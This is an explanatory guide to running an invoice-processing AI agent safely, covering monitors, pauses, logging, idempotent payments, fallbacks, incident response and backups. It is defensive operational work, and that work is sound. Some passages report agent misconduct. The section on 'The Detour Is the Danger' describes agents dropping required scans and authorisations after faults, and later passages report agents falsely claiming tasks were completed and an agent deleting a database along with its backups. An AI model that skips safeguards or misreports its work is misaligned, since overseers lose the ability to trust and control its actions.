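*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that detects when agents repeat themselves. On coding tasks, its strictest setting raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. On retail tasks, the monitor triggered too often because its simplified model of the work made healthy and failing runs look alike. The invented company therefore counts only calls with identical inputs as repeats, so looking up five different orders does not trigger a pause. The limit of 40 actions catches loops in which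 the inputs change slightly each time.

#### One task, one tool or the whole agent

The company pauses the smallest part of the system that could contain the cause. If a problem affects one invoice, the company stops that task and sends the invoice to a clerk, while the agent continues with the others. If the same problem appears with one tool across several invoices, the company pauses that tool. For example, the agent can still match invoices and draft entries while the payment tool is paused.

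The company stops the whole agent when it can no longer trust the agent's identity, version or log. For example, if a payment is missing from the log, other entries may be missing too. The company also has to revoke the agent's access, in case a thief is using the payment token. If the only problem is that a bank or other service is failing, a circuit breaker can stop calls to that service without stopping the whole agent.

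The gate enforces each pause by blocking requests from the paused task, tool or agent. Workflows that have already started may continue, so the alert lists any that are still running.

An outsider could also cause pauses deliberately. Ten hostile emails in an hour might trigger enough blocks to stop the payment tool. The company accepts this risk because late payments cost less than diverted ones, but it ensures that a single email can stop only the task handling it.

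### Storing less personal data

A log that contains every prompt and document is a second copy of the accounts mailbox. It includes sole traders' addresses and bank details, and perhaps a supplier's explanation that illness delayed an invoice. An HR agent's log would be even more sensitive. More employees may be able to read the log than the mailbox, and a thief could get everything by breaking into one system.

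Published advice differs on how much to keep in an agent's logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comprehensive logs, including the agent's internal reasoning, but warn that these can be large and repetitive. OpenAI recommends keeping references and decision details while minimising or redacting sensitive content.

Privacy is the main reason to store less text. Storage cost is a weak reason because the text takes up little space. In *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026), agents that handled 371 simulated coffee-shop orders processed about 4.3 million tokens, or word fragments. At the same rate, handling 400 invoices a day would produce less than 20 megabytes of text daily, excluding scans.

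The invented company separates the short action record from the full content:

| What it stores | For how long (invented) | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The action record, with document numbers and the last four digits of accounts | Seven years, with the accounting records | Accounts, security and auditors |
| Full prompts, model output and tool replies | 45 days, or until an investigation ends | Two security staff, with a log of each access |
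| Original emails and invoices | As the company already does | The people who already have access |

The action record also includes a fingerprint of each document, a short code that software calculates from the file. If anyone changes an invoice, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the record, so the company can prove which version the agent read without storing another copy. Fingerprints do not hide short values such as account numbers, because an attacker can calculate the code for every possible number and compare the results.

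The 45-day limit is a compromise. If the accounts team finds some errors only when it reconciles the books after 20 working days, a two-week limit would delete the prompts before anyone knew they were needed. Keeping full content only for runs that trigger an alert would leave the company with none for the harmful runs that the monitors missed.

A model-based monitor creates another privacy risk if an outside vendor runs it, because the vendor receives whatever the monitor reads. Anthropic found that its reviewer performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tools' replies. The invented company can therefore start by sending its monitor only the task and the proposed action, with names and account numbers masked, and add more data only if tests show the monitor needs it.

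## Building the fallback path for failed steps and outages

When a monitor pauses the invented agent or the bank stops responding, 400 invoices still arrive the next day. The company needs a fallback path, a planned way to finish, defer or hand over the work. The right response depends on what has failed:

| Situation | Example (invented) | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A step clearly failed | The ledger rejects an entry because a cost code is missing | Correct the entry and send it again, or give it to a clerk |
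| A step's result is unknown | The bank accepts a payment, but the reply never arrives | Find out what happened before starting a new payment |
| A service is down | Every call to the bank has failed for several minutes | Stop calling and hold the payments |
| The agent or model is unavailable or unreliable | The model's vendor has an outage, or monitoring has paused the agent | Move the work to another route |

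Error messages help distinguish types of failure, but some are misleading. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, separates errors in the request, network failures and failures on Stripe's own servers. If a request lacks a required field, the sender can correct it and try again. After a network failure, the sender may not know whether the payment went through. Stripe also tells customers to treat the outcome of a server error with the code 500 as unknown, because the operation may have taken effect despite the error.

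### A payment that times out

Suppose the invented agent requests the $4,180 payment to the packaging supplier:

1. **14:00:00:** the action gate approves the request, and the connector sends it to the bank.
2. **14:00:02:** the bank accepts the payment.
3. **14:00:03:** the connection drops before the bank's reply arrives.
4. **14:00:30:** the connector stops waiting and records a timeout.
5. **14:00:31:** the connector sends the request again, and the bank makes a second payment.

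The supplier now has $8,360. The gate had marked the invoice as "being paid", so it would have blocked a second request from the model. But the connector sits between the gate and the bank, so its automatic retry never passes through the gate.

#### The idempotency key

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request has no second effect. In the invented company, the gate creates the key "pay-7731-1" and saves it before the first attempt, so it survives a restart. The bank stores the key with the result. If the connector repeats the request with the same key, the bank returns the original result instead of paying again.

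This protection has limits that the company should check with each provider:

- **Details:** the repeated request must be identical. Stripe returns an error if the same key arrives with a different amount, for example.
- **Time:** keys expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the main version of its interface, and Lead Bank, an American bank, for 48 hours. The period is only 30 minutes in Chargebee's *Idempotent requests*, the documentation of a billing platform.
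- **Route:** a clerk who makes the same payment on the bank's website does not send the key, so the bank treats it as a new payment.

A payment that times out at 6 p.m. on Friday is 62 hours old by 8 a.m. on Monday, so none of these three periods is certain to cover it. Once the period has passed, Stripe advises customers to find out what happened before retrying with either the old key or a new one.

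#### The status query

The company can send the bank a status query to check a payment by its reference. If the bank has paid, the company records the payment and continues the workflow. If the bank has permanently rejected the payment, the company can correct the problem and try again.

The answer "not found" is harder to use. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a test of how agents recover from timeouts, distinguish three situations that can all produce it:

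| What happened to the first request | New payment without the key | Repeat with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| It failed and can no longer take effect | Supplier paid once | Supplier paid once |
| The bank is still processing it | Supplier paid twice | Supplier paid once |
| The bank has paid, but its list is out of date | Supplier paid twice | Supplier paid once |

Their rule for a justified retry follows from the table:

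**retry allowed = valid original key OR proof that the first attempt has ended without any effect**

A "not found" result alone doesn't prove that a payment request has failed, because the request may still be in progress. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking cannot solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress. Without that limit, any procedure that eventually sends a new payment after finding nothing will pay twice if the first request arrives later.

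Waiting works if there is such a limit. Suppose the bank guarantees that it completes or discards every request within 10 minutes, and that its payment list is never more than two minutes out of date. The company can then trust "not found" after 12 minutes.

The company needs the key to make a quick retry safe, and it needs the query when the key has expired or the bank keeps returning an error. Stripe, for example, stores a 500 error and returns it each time it receives the same key, so the company can't learn the payment's status by retrying.

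### How agents handle unknown results

Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated business services. When a payment or other change had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the first request was still in progress, the same models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again caused duplicates, mostly because they waited for the search list to update rather than for the request to finish.

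The rate was 74% when the network delivered a single request twice. The agent receives no error in this case, so only a key sent with the first request can help.

Offering a key for every type of change reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% across the faults Li tested. None of the 432 retries of unfinished requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. When delays varied widely, agents completed the work exactly once in only 84% of runs even with waits of up to an hour, compared with 94% when software attached keys automatically.

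These services were simulated, and the agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. Duplicates became more common without that instruction, so agents with ordinary instructions may produce more of them.

#### Who should manage the key

The software around the model should create and reuse the key, so that the model never has to choose one. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, a valid key and an invalid one. When they labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", the model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", the model reused the valid key in only 10 and retried with the invalid one in 11. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The test covered four software tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so the exact rates may not apply to invoices.

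#### Checking before a retry

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) includes a task in which an agent records an invoice. The paper compares blind retries with software that first checks the record and then retries with a key only if the change is missing. At three increasing fault rates, blind retries caused duplicates in 32%, 52% and 76% of runs, compared with 0%, 16% and 20% with the check and the key.

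Each figure comes from only 25 simulated runs with one small model, and the researchers had told the comparison agent not to check or use keys. A current model without such instructions would probably do better. The study is more useful for its definition of a successful check, which requires more than finding a row for the invoice, because a fault may have stopped the work before the system filled in the amount. The invented company therefore compares the supplier, invoice number, amount, account and status.

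### Limiting retries

Retries work well for brief faults, but they can prolong an outage by giving an overloaded service more work. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends a maximum number of retries, growing delays and some randomness in their timing. A common formula doubles the delay each time:

**delay before retry *n* = first delay × 2ⁿ⁻¹**

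The hypothetical connector retries after delays of 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, then stops and reports the result as unknown. It varies each delay randomly so that 40 requests that fail together don't all retry at the same moment.

Only one layer should retry. If the harness, workflow platform and connector each make up to three attempts, the bank can receive 27 requests (3 × 3 × 3) for one payment. Retries that the model cannot detect are especially risky for actions without an idempotency key. In Li's tests, adding automatic retries reduced the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%.

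Increasing the delay between retries does not fix a long overload. Brooker (2022) explains that longer delays help when there are only a few clients and each waits for a response before sending more work. With many clients, new ones keep arriving and sending requests, unaffected by the delays imposed on earlier clients. The delayed requests are still sent later, so the total amount of work does not fall.

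A shared retry quota limits the total number of retries. In the standard mode described in AWS's *Retry behavior*, each retry uses part of the quota and successful requests refill it. If a company allows 20 retries across all its tasks and nothing succeeds, the twenty-first retry has to wait, even if it is for a new invoice.

#### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service after a set number of errors and tests the service before resuming. Microsoft's *Circuit breaker* describes three states, which the invented company uses for its bank connection:

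1. **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
2. **Open:** after three failed calls in a row, the breaker blocks new calls for ten minutes. Payments go into a queue.
3. **Half-open:** when the ten minutes are over, the breaker lets one test call through. A success closes the breaker, and a failure opens it for another ten minutes.

The test call is a status query, because a real payment could add another unknown result. The breaker counts timeouts and server errors but ignores rejected requests, because three invoices with missing fields could otherwise stop calls to a bank that is working normally.

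The threshold has to suit the amount of traffic. A busy website might set it at 50 failures a minute, but an agent that makes ten payments an hour would never reach that number. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* also advises letting administrators open or close the breaker manually. The accounts team could then open it before planned maintenance at the bank.

When the breaker opens, the company puts payments it has not sent in one queue and payments with an unknown result in another. It can send the first group once the bank is available again and the gate has repeated its checks, but it has to look up every payment in the second group.

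### Choosing a fallback

If the outage lasts, the company can use another route for the work. Each one brings a new risk:

| Fallback | Where it helps (invented) | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | The usual vendor has an outage | It makes different mistakes, may be easier to mislead, and sends invoice data to a second vendor |
| Fixed-rule software | Invoices that match their orders exactly | It applies outdated rules or misreads a changed layout |
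| Read-only or draft mode | The agent can still read invoices but has made wrong payments | Clerks approve drafts without checking them |
| Queue | An outage of a few hours | Requests go out after the facts have changed, or all at once |
| Staff | Long outages and unusual invoices | People have limited time, make slips and may have more access than the agent |

Switching to another model is the most tempting fallback because work can continue as before. The substitute should already have passed the same tests as the usual model, and it should start with drafts unless it has also earned permission to make payments through live work. Switching models won't help if the bank's systems are down.

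Queues suit invoices because few suppliers expect payment within the hour. Restarting the queue is risky, though, because a clerk may already have paid an invoice by hand or a supplier's bank account may have changed. The gate therefore repeats all its checks on each payment and still limits payments to ten an hour.

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues against most software fallbacks because they are hard to test, can fail themselves and may contain faults that nobody notices for years. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping site kept delivery times in a cache, a fast temporary store. If the cache failed, the web servers were meant to query the main database directly. When all the caches failed at about the same time, these queries locked up the database, which took down the whole site and stopped warehouses around the world. The cache failure alone would only have hidden delivery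 times.

AWS prefers to make the main path more reliable rather than add a fallback. The example company can do this for its own software, but not for its bank or its model vendor. Its work can also be delayed longer than a web page request. The company could reasonably queue the work first, then switch to drafts or fixed rules, and bring in staff before payments are due.

### When to stop and when to continue

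When the action gate cannot complete a check, it normally fails closed, which means it blocks the action. If it failed open, the action would proceed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to people, but also that they keep partial functionality when some functions fail. A company can follow both recommendations by deciding separately for each action whether a failure should stop it. For example, the hypothetical agent can keep matching invoices while a missing check blocks payments.

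For a rough comparison, the company can stop an action when:

**chance of harm without the check × size of the harm > cost of the delay**

If 1% of unchecked payments were wrong and the money couldn't be recovered, skipping the check on a $4,180 invoice would cost an average of $41.80. Paying a day late at 10% annual interest would cost about $1.15, so the payment should wait.

Stopping can also do more harm than continuing. Suppose the company owes $3,000 for electricity, and there is a 10% chance that the power company will cut power tomorrow to a cold store holding $60,000 of stock. The expected loss is $6,000 from waiting and $30 from skipping the check. The agent still should not skip it, because a manager can replace the missing check and avoid the delay by phoning the power company on a known number, confirming the bill and paying it.

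Sometimes there is no time to replace a failed step. An agent that passes reports of gas leaks to an emergency team should send the alert even if the software that removes personal details has failed. The owner should approve such exceptions in advance, for one named action and a limited time, and have someone review each use.

The formula is unreliable for security checks because it treats the outage and the harmful request as unrelated. An attacker who can disable a check can send a fraudulent invoice while it is down, so the chance of harm may be far above 1%.

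### Agents that drop a failed check

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the failed step is a safeguard. The attacker only has to make a protective service fail, for example by using up a request quota that the agent shares with other software. The agent then looks for another way to finish the task and may leave out the protection. The attacker doesn't need to change the agent's instructions or hide text in a document.

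The researchers ran seven models on 12 tasks, each with a required check. The agents had to keep a copy of a file before changing it, scan and authorise a file before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. Each model did each task three times under three conditions, for a total of 756 runs:

| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection lost at any point | Protection lost after a fault |
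|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| Faults aimed at the protective service | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

In 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, the agent still finished the task. A company that checked only whether the task was completed would have counted those runs as successes.

The targeted faults caused more losses partly because random faults hit the protective service less often. The first row shows that agents also acted without the required protection in 84 of the 251 runs without an added fault. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a check after a targeted fault, but it had acted without protection from the start in 25 of its 36 targeted-fault runs. An outage therefore worsens an existing weakness that fixing the protective service would not remove.

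#### Clearer errors did not solve it

In a second experiment with 1,296 runs on four models, the researchers varied the error messages and the number of failures. Agents dropped the protection after 43 of 143 messages that reported an explicit failure and after 48 of 142 that reported an unknown status. In 68 runs, they continued with an unprotected action even after a verification tool correctly reported that the check had not succeeded.

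The model DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection more often after repeated failures, in 7 of 36 runs after one planned failure and 20 of 36 after three. Qwen Plus did not show this pattern. In one condition, it encountered the planned failure in only 11 of 36 runs, but it lost protection in all 11. Better error messages may help some agents, but they cannot replace a check the agent is unable to skip.

#### The ARGUS design

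The researchers then built ARGUS, software that attaches each requirement to the action's effect, whichever tools the agent uses. It has three parts:

- **A record of requirements:** for an upload, ARGUS requires a successful scan and a valid authorisation. The evidence applies only to one version of the file and one destination, so changing the file cancels the scan. If the scanner fails, the requirement remains.
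- **A test of the new plan:** ARGUS tries the agent's proposed detour on copies of the files. It accepts a plan that copies a file before editing it, but rejects one that makes the copy afterwards, because the original would be gone.
- **A check at the moment of action:** ARGUS checks the current evidence again immediately before each sensitive action, whether the agent is following an approved plan or calling a tool directly.

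The ARGUS test ran four models on the same 12 tasks, with and without faults, for a total of 864 runs. One third of the runs had no enforcement. In another third, ARGUS only blocked unprotected actions, and in the rest it also told the agent how to recover safely. All 97 violations occurred in the 288 runs without enforcement.

Blocking alone left some legitimate work unfinished. With faults present, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks under blocking and 21 of 33 with recovery guidance. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 under blocking and 35 of 35 with guidance. The agents carried out only 21 of the tested detour plans across the experiment, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the guidance.

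*The Detour Is the Danger* notes that a correctly built gate should produce zero violations, so this result is limited evidence about the models themselves. The protection covers only actions that pass through the gate, and a company could still leave a tool outside it. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may skip fewer checks.

The researchers also tested payments, using scripted steps instead of an agent. Changing a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit. In 112 cases across four types of work, the permission expired or otherwise changed after planning. The basic version of ARGUS rejected none of the resulting actions, while a version that checked the current permission rejected all 112. A queued payment therefore needs a fresh permission check when it leaves the queue.

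### Keeping the same checks on every route

Every fallback must meet the same required checks as the normal route, because changing the route doesn't make a harmful action safer. A malicious file is just as dangerous when the scanner is down, and a payment to the wrong account costs the same whoever sends it. The fallback can use a different tool for a check if that tool gives the same protection.

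Suppose the invented company scans every invoice attachment for malicious code before anyone opens it, and the scanner fails at ten in the morning:

| Proposed detour (invented) | Does it meet the requirement? |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the file without a scan | No |
| Another model opens the file | No, because changing the model does not scan the file |
| A clerk opens the file on an office computer | No, and the clerk's computer may have wider access than the agent |
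| A second scanner checks the file | Yes, if the company has confirmed that it detects the same threats |
| The agent continues with a file scanned at nine | Yes, if the file's fingerprint has not changed |
| The file waits in a queue | Yes, because nobody opens it |
| A clerk phones the supplier for the invoice details | Yes, because nobody opens the file. The usual payment checks still apply |

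For the third row, the mail system should hold unscanned attachments back from staff as well as from the agent, because a clerk under pressure may open 50 of them in an hour. This case is easy to miss because giving the work to a person sounds safe.

The company's gate enforces the rule by requiring either a record of a successful scan of the exact file or a manager's record of the phone call. When the scanner's circuit breaker is open, the gate treats the scan as missing. If the gate let the workflow continue, an attacker could bypass the check by causing three errors in a row to open the breaker.

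### How much work staff can take over

Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to process an invoice without the agent. The 400 invoices that arrive each day then need 2,400 minutes, or 40 staff hours. Two people with seven working hours each can clear 140 invoices, so the backlog grows by 260 a day:

**daily backlog = new invoices − (staff × working minutes ÷ minutes per invoice)**

When the agent returns and handles the new invoices again, the same two clerks can work through the backlog at 140 a day:

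| Length of outage | Backlog | Time for two clerks to clear it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | 260 | 2 days |
| 3 working days | 780 | 6 days |
| 5 working days | 1,300 | 10 days |
| 20 working days | 5,200 | 38 days |

The company would need six people to keep up from the first day. Raising the agent's payment limit would clear the backlog faster, but it would also increase the possible loss just after a failure.

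Combining fallbacks helps more. Suppose fixed-rule software can draft 240 simple invoices a day, and a clerk can check each draft in one minute. The checks take four hours, which leaves two clerks ten hours between them, enough to process 100 other invoices. The backlog then grows by 60 a day instead of 260. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the software leaves the difficult invoices to the clerks. If those take nine minutes each, the backlog grows by 94 a day.

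The company sorts invoices by due date, because processing them in order of arrival could leave one due today waiting behind 200 due next month. It then gives priority to sole traders and to suppliers that could stop an essential service. If no more than 140 invoices are urgent on any day, two clerks can at first pay them all on time. But every invoice in the backlog eventually falls due, so the company sets a date by which it must bring in more staff.

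### Handing over unfinished work

Staff who take over in the middle of a task need to know which steps are complete and which are uncertain. For the payment that timed out, the handover note might look like this:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Work | Invoice 7731, packaging supplier, $4,180, due Friday |
| Completed | File scanned, order and delivery matched, invoice posted to the ledger |
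| Unknown | Payment sent at 14:00 on Tuesday with key pay-7731-1. No reply |
| Do not | Pay again, on any route, until the bank confirms the result |
| Next step | Search the bank's list for the key. If the payment is missing, phone the bank |
| Deadline | The key expires at 14:00 on Wednesday. Decide by noon on Friday |
| Responsible | The clerk on duty, then the accounts manager |

The note's "do not" line matters most, because the bank's website doesn't use the company's key. The finance system also keeps the invoice marked "being paid", so a clerk who hasn't read the note cannot start another payment there. If the supplier has already been paid twice, the clerk passes the case to the person responsible for reversing completed steps.

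The harness should fill in the note from the action log and the business systems, without relying on the agent's summary. Li found that agents reported their task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they caused a duplicate. The company also copies the updated notes to a shared folder every 15 minutes, because it may not be able to create them after the harness fails.

#### Practice runs

AWS recommends using an essential fallback as often as possible in normal operation, so that it works as predictably as the main route. The same reasoning applies to staff. If the agent handles nearly every invoice for a year, clerks may forget how to process one by hand, new employees may never learn, and unused accounts may lose access.

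One afternoon a month, the invented company's clerks process 40 real invoices without the agent, which takes four staff hours at six minutes per invoice. Different clerks take part each time, and they work from a handover note that includes one test-platform payment whose result is unknown. Twice a year, the company switches the agent off for a day and includes a failed scanner in the exercise.

The supervisor records how long the work takes, which mistakes occur and whether anyone skips a required check. If the average time per invoice rises from six minutes to nine, two people can clear only 93 invoices a day. The company then updates its staffing plan and schedules more practice.

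## Stopping the agent, repairing records and restarting

A fallback path keeps invoices moving while the agent is off, but someone still has to correct the mistakes the agent has already made. Suppose the invented company installs new gate rules at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and an error in them removes the check that the purchase order and the payment name the same supplier. At 2 p.m. on Thursday, a clerk comparing randomly chosen payments with the original documents finds one that went to the wrong supplier. By then the agent has handled 1,050 invoices under the new rules, and nobody knows how many other payments are wrong.

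### The first two hours

OpenAI divides incident response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. The invented company's plan assigns each of the early steps to one role, with a deputy for nights and holidays:

| Time limit | Step | Who does it | How they know it worked (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Halt running tasks | Clerk on duty | The gate receives no new requests from the agent |
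| 10 minutes | Revoke credentials | Security officer on call | The payment system refuses one of the agent's old tokens |
| 15 minutes | Disable triggers and hold queued workflows | Workflow engineer on call | A test email starts nothing, and every waiting workflow is on a list |
| 45 minutes | Preserve evidence | Security analyst | A second person can open the copies |
| 2 hours | Find every affected record | Accounts manager, with a finance-systems engineer | Each of the agent's actions has the label "right", "wrong" or "unknown" |

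The clerk needs nobody's approval to stop the agent, because an unnecessary stop only delays some invoices.

Stopping an agent late can increase the damage, because the agent can act on its first mistake and make others, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). For example, the invoice agent might find that a supplier's balance looks wrong and "correct" it with a second bad entry.

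### Why halting and revoking are separate

Halting stops the software that runs the agent, while revoking cancels the agent's permission to use other systems. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. Each step therefore leaves something running:

| What the company has done | What can still happen (invented) |
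|---|---|
| Halted the agent | Anyone with a copy of its token can start payments |
| Revoked its credentials | The model keeps working through any tool that needs no credential, and workflows that have already started continue under the platform's own account |
| Both | A payment that the agent scheduled at noon leaves at six |
| Both, and held all queued workflows | The bank completes transfers it has already accepted |

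Revocation can also take effect late. Some systems check each token with the issuing service, so they reject a cancelled one immediately. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires. The invented company's delegated credentials last five minutes, so the security officer waits that long and then tries an old one to confirm that it is rejected. A permanent key never expires, so the officer has to cancel it at the system that accepts it.

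The company normally halts the agent first because that is quickest. If the payment log shows signs that someone has stolen the agent's token, the security officer revokes the token first, since halting the agent doesn't stop a thief from using a copy.

OpenAI advises companies to revoke the narrowest set of permissions that covers the problem. In the example company, clerks pay through a separate account, so they can keep making payments while the agent has no access. If they shared the agent's payment credential, revoking it would also block the clerks who are supposed to take over.

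### Finding everything the fault touched

Repairs overwrite evidence, so the company copies the evidence first. The analyst suspends the agent's software instead of deleting it, because its memory may hold text that isn't in any log. The analyst then saves the gate rules, the logs, the supplier file, the ledger and the bank's payment list, and turns off the setting that automatically deletes prompts after 45 days.

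The search for affected records should follow the cause, because the first symptom is only one of its effects. If the accounts manager looked only for payments to wrong suppliers, she would miss address changes made under the same faulty rules. She runs four searches:

1. **The agent's actions:** every action since eight on Tuesday, from the action record.
2. **Downstream changes:** everything those actions triggered, such as new due dates and approval requests.
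3. **Missing entries:** payments and ledger entries from the agent's account that the action record does not contain.
4. **Later use:** reports, approvals and supplier calls in which staff relied on a wrong record.

The third search matters most if someone may have used the agent's credentials without going through the agent. OpenAI recommends judging how serious an incident is by asking what changed, what is still active, and whether other deployments are exposed. A second agent that uses the same gate rules would need the same four searches.

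The invented company finds 31 wrong jobs among the 1,050.

### Compensating actions and the saga method

A database can usually cancel a half-finished change as if it had never happened. To do this, it keeps the affected records locked until the change is complete. A job that lasts hours or days would keep those records locked for that long and delay all the shorter jobs that need them.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into a series of smaller transactions that each take effect at once. They called the series a saga. If a step fails, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what the earlier steps did. With *T* for a step and *C* for the action that compensates it, a saga of *n* steps ends in one of two ways:

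**T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ** (every step succeeds)

**T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁** (the job fails after step *j*, and the system compensates in reverse order)

The 1987 method was designed for a single database, but software developers later applied it to jobs that run across several services, each with its own database. *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* gives the example of a trip with several bookings, where a failure halfway could lead the customer to try again and book everything twice. An agent's job has the same structure, because no single database controls the ledger, the bank and the mail system.

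A compensating action offsets the earlier step without erasing it. *What Is Saga Pattern?*, an explanation by the software vendor Tacnode, notes that sagas give up isolation, which means other people and programs can see and use a step's result before the job is finished.

#### One wrong job

One of the 31 jobs began on Thursday at 11:20. A sole trader who repairs packing machines emailed an invoice for $3,600, with her new address and a request for payment within 30 days. Her business name is almost the same as the packaging supplier's, and the agent confused the two. It took four steps:

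| What the agent did (invented) | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the packaging supplier the repairer's address and changed its payment terms from 60 days to 30 | Restore both, and withdraw the approval requests that the change triggered | Any of the supplier's invoices that the company has already paid early |
| Posted the $3,600 invoice to the packaging supplier's account | Post a reversing entry, then post the invoice to the repairer's account | Both entries stay in the ledger, and reports already sent show the wrong balance |
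| Scheduled a payment of $3,600 to the packaging supplier for six o'clock | Cancel it before six | Nothing, if the cancellation is in time |
| Emailed the packaging supplier a notice with the repairer's address | Send a correction and ask the supplier to delete the notice | The supplier has seen the address |

If the payment had left at six, nobody could have recalled it, because the company pays by instant transfer. The accounts manager would have had to ask the supplier to return the $3,600 or deduct it from the next invoice, and the supplier might have refused or gone out of business first. Nothing can undo the email, because anyone who read the address may still remember it after a correction.

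All four steps in this job succeeded, so the saga was technically complete. The company learned only later that the steps were wrong. The same compensating actions still work, but staff and suppliers have had hours to act on the results.

The order also needs adjusting, because strict reverse order would begin with the correction email. The company cancels the payment first because that step has a deadline, and emails the supplier last, when it can state the final position.

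#### When the repair causes new errors

A compensating action is an ordinary change to a business system, so it can trigger other workflows. When the company restores the 60-day terms, the finance system recalculates due dates again and sends the supplier another notice. The engineer therefore uses the test platform to trace the repair's effects, and switches off unwanted notices before running the repair 31 times.

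Repairs also need idempotency keys. If the repair script stops after 17 jobs and someone starts it again, it must not reverse the first 17 ledger entries a second time. Repairs must pass the same required checks as any other posting or payment. A clerk approves the list of repairs, and a fixed script makes the changes while the agent stays off.

The company can make future repairs easier by having the agent take irreversible steps last, after every check has passed. If the finance system had held supplier notices until the end of the day, the company could have deleted this one at two o'clock.

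### Restoring a backup or repairing selectively

Restoring Monday night's backup would remove all 31 errors, but it would also remove the 1,019 invoices that the agent handled correctly and everything clerks entered in those three days. Entering the 1,019 invoices again at six minutes each would take about 102 staff hours, while repairing the 31 jobs at 20 minutes each would take about ten.

If the ledger is restored to its Monday state, it will also no longer match the bank's records, which would still show the payments the company made on Tuesday and Wednesday. The ledger would list those invoices as unpaid, and because the gate checks an invoice's status there, it could let the agent pay them again.

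The company therefore restores the backup to a separate system and uses it only for comparison. For each field that the agent changed, a script compares the value before the change, the value the agent wrote and the current value:

| Payment terms before | Agent wrote | Now | Repair (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days | 30 days | Restore 60 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 60 days | None, because someone has already corrected it |
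| 60 days | 30 days | 45 days | A clerk decides, because someone has changed the terms since |

The last row could record a genuine agreement that the purchasing team reached on Wednesday. A script that restored 60 days everywhere would erase it.

This comparison is faster if the action record stores the old value of each field next to the new one. Otherwise the company has to find old values in the backup, which lacks any change a clerk made after the backup was taken and before the agent's edit.

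A full restore is the better choice when an agent or an intruder has destroyed the database, or when the company can no longer trust the action record. Before anyone makes payments from the restored system, the company has to compare it with the bank's list of payments and mark every paid invoice as paid.

### Backups that the agent cannot reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot use its credentials to delete it. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) quotes a security specialist who observed that, in the PocketOS deletion, the interface that gave the agent its power also held the backups. A live mirror of the database has a similar weakness because it copies a deletion within seconds.

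The invented company follows the common rule of keeping three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. The backup service reads from the finance system under its own account, and no credential on the workflow platform gives access to the backup service. No one, not even an administrator, can change or delete a copy for 60 days.

An error might not be found until the reconciliation after 20 working days. The copies have to go back further than that, or every copy could contain the error.

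#### The lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, after losing the finished edit. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the edit, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026).

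TV4 disputes this. Its investigation found that human error caused the deletion and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Programme director Mia Lindqvist attributed the problem to a failed backup. TV4's finding is better evidence than an anonymous claim, although the broadcaster was investigating its own programme. The coverage does not explain what the human error was or why the backup failed.

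The raw footage survived the confirmed loss, but the editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere moved from November 22 to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's figure of hundreds of days of lost work. In an accounts department, the original emails and invoices serve the same purpose as the raw footage. If the hypothetical company lost 20 working days of ledger entries and had no backup, it could rebuild them from the mailbox, but 8,000 invoices at six minutes each would take 800 staff hours.

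#### Two targets and a monthly test

A company needs one target for how much recent work it can afford to lose and another for how long recovery may take. Specialists call them the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective. The time between backups determines the first:

**most work lost = invoices per hour × hours since the last usable backup**

If the 400 invoices arrive evenly over eight hours, the figures are:

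| Time between backups | Most invoices lost | Staff time to enter them again |
|---|---|---|
| One working day | 400 | 40 hours |
| One hour | 50 | 5 hours |
| Five minutes | About 4 | 25 minutes |

The backup in the formula must be usable. If nightly backups have failed unnoticed for ten working days, the company can lose 4,000 invoices. A completion message shows only that the backup software finished running, so it doesn't confirm that the backup is usable.

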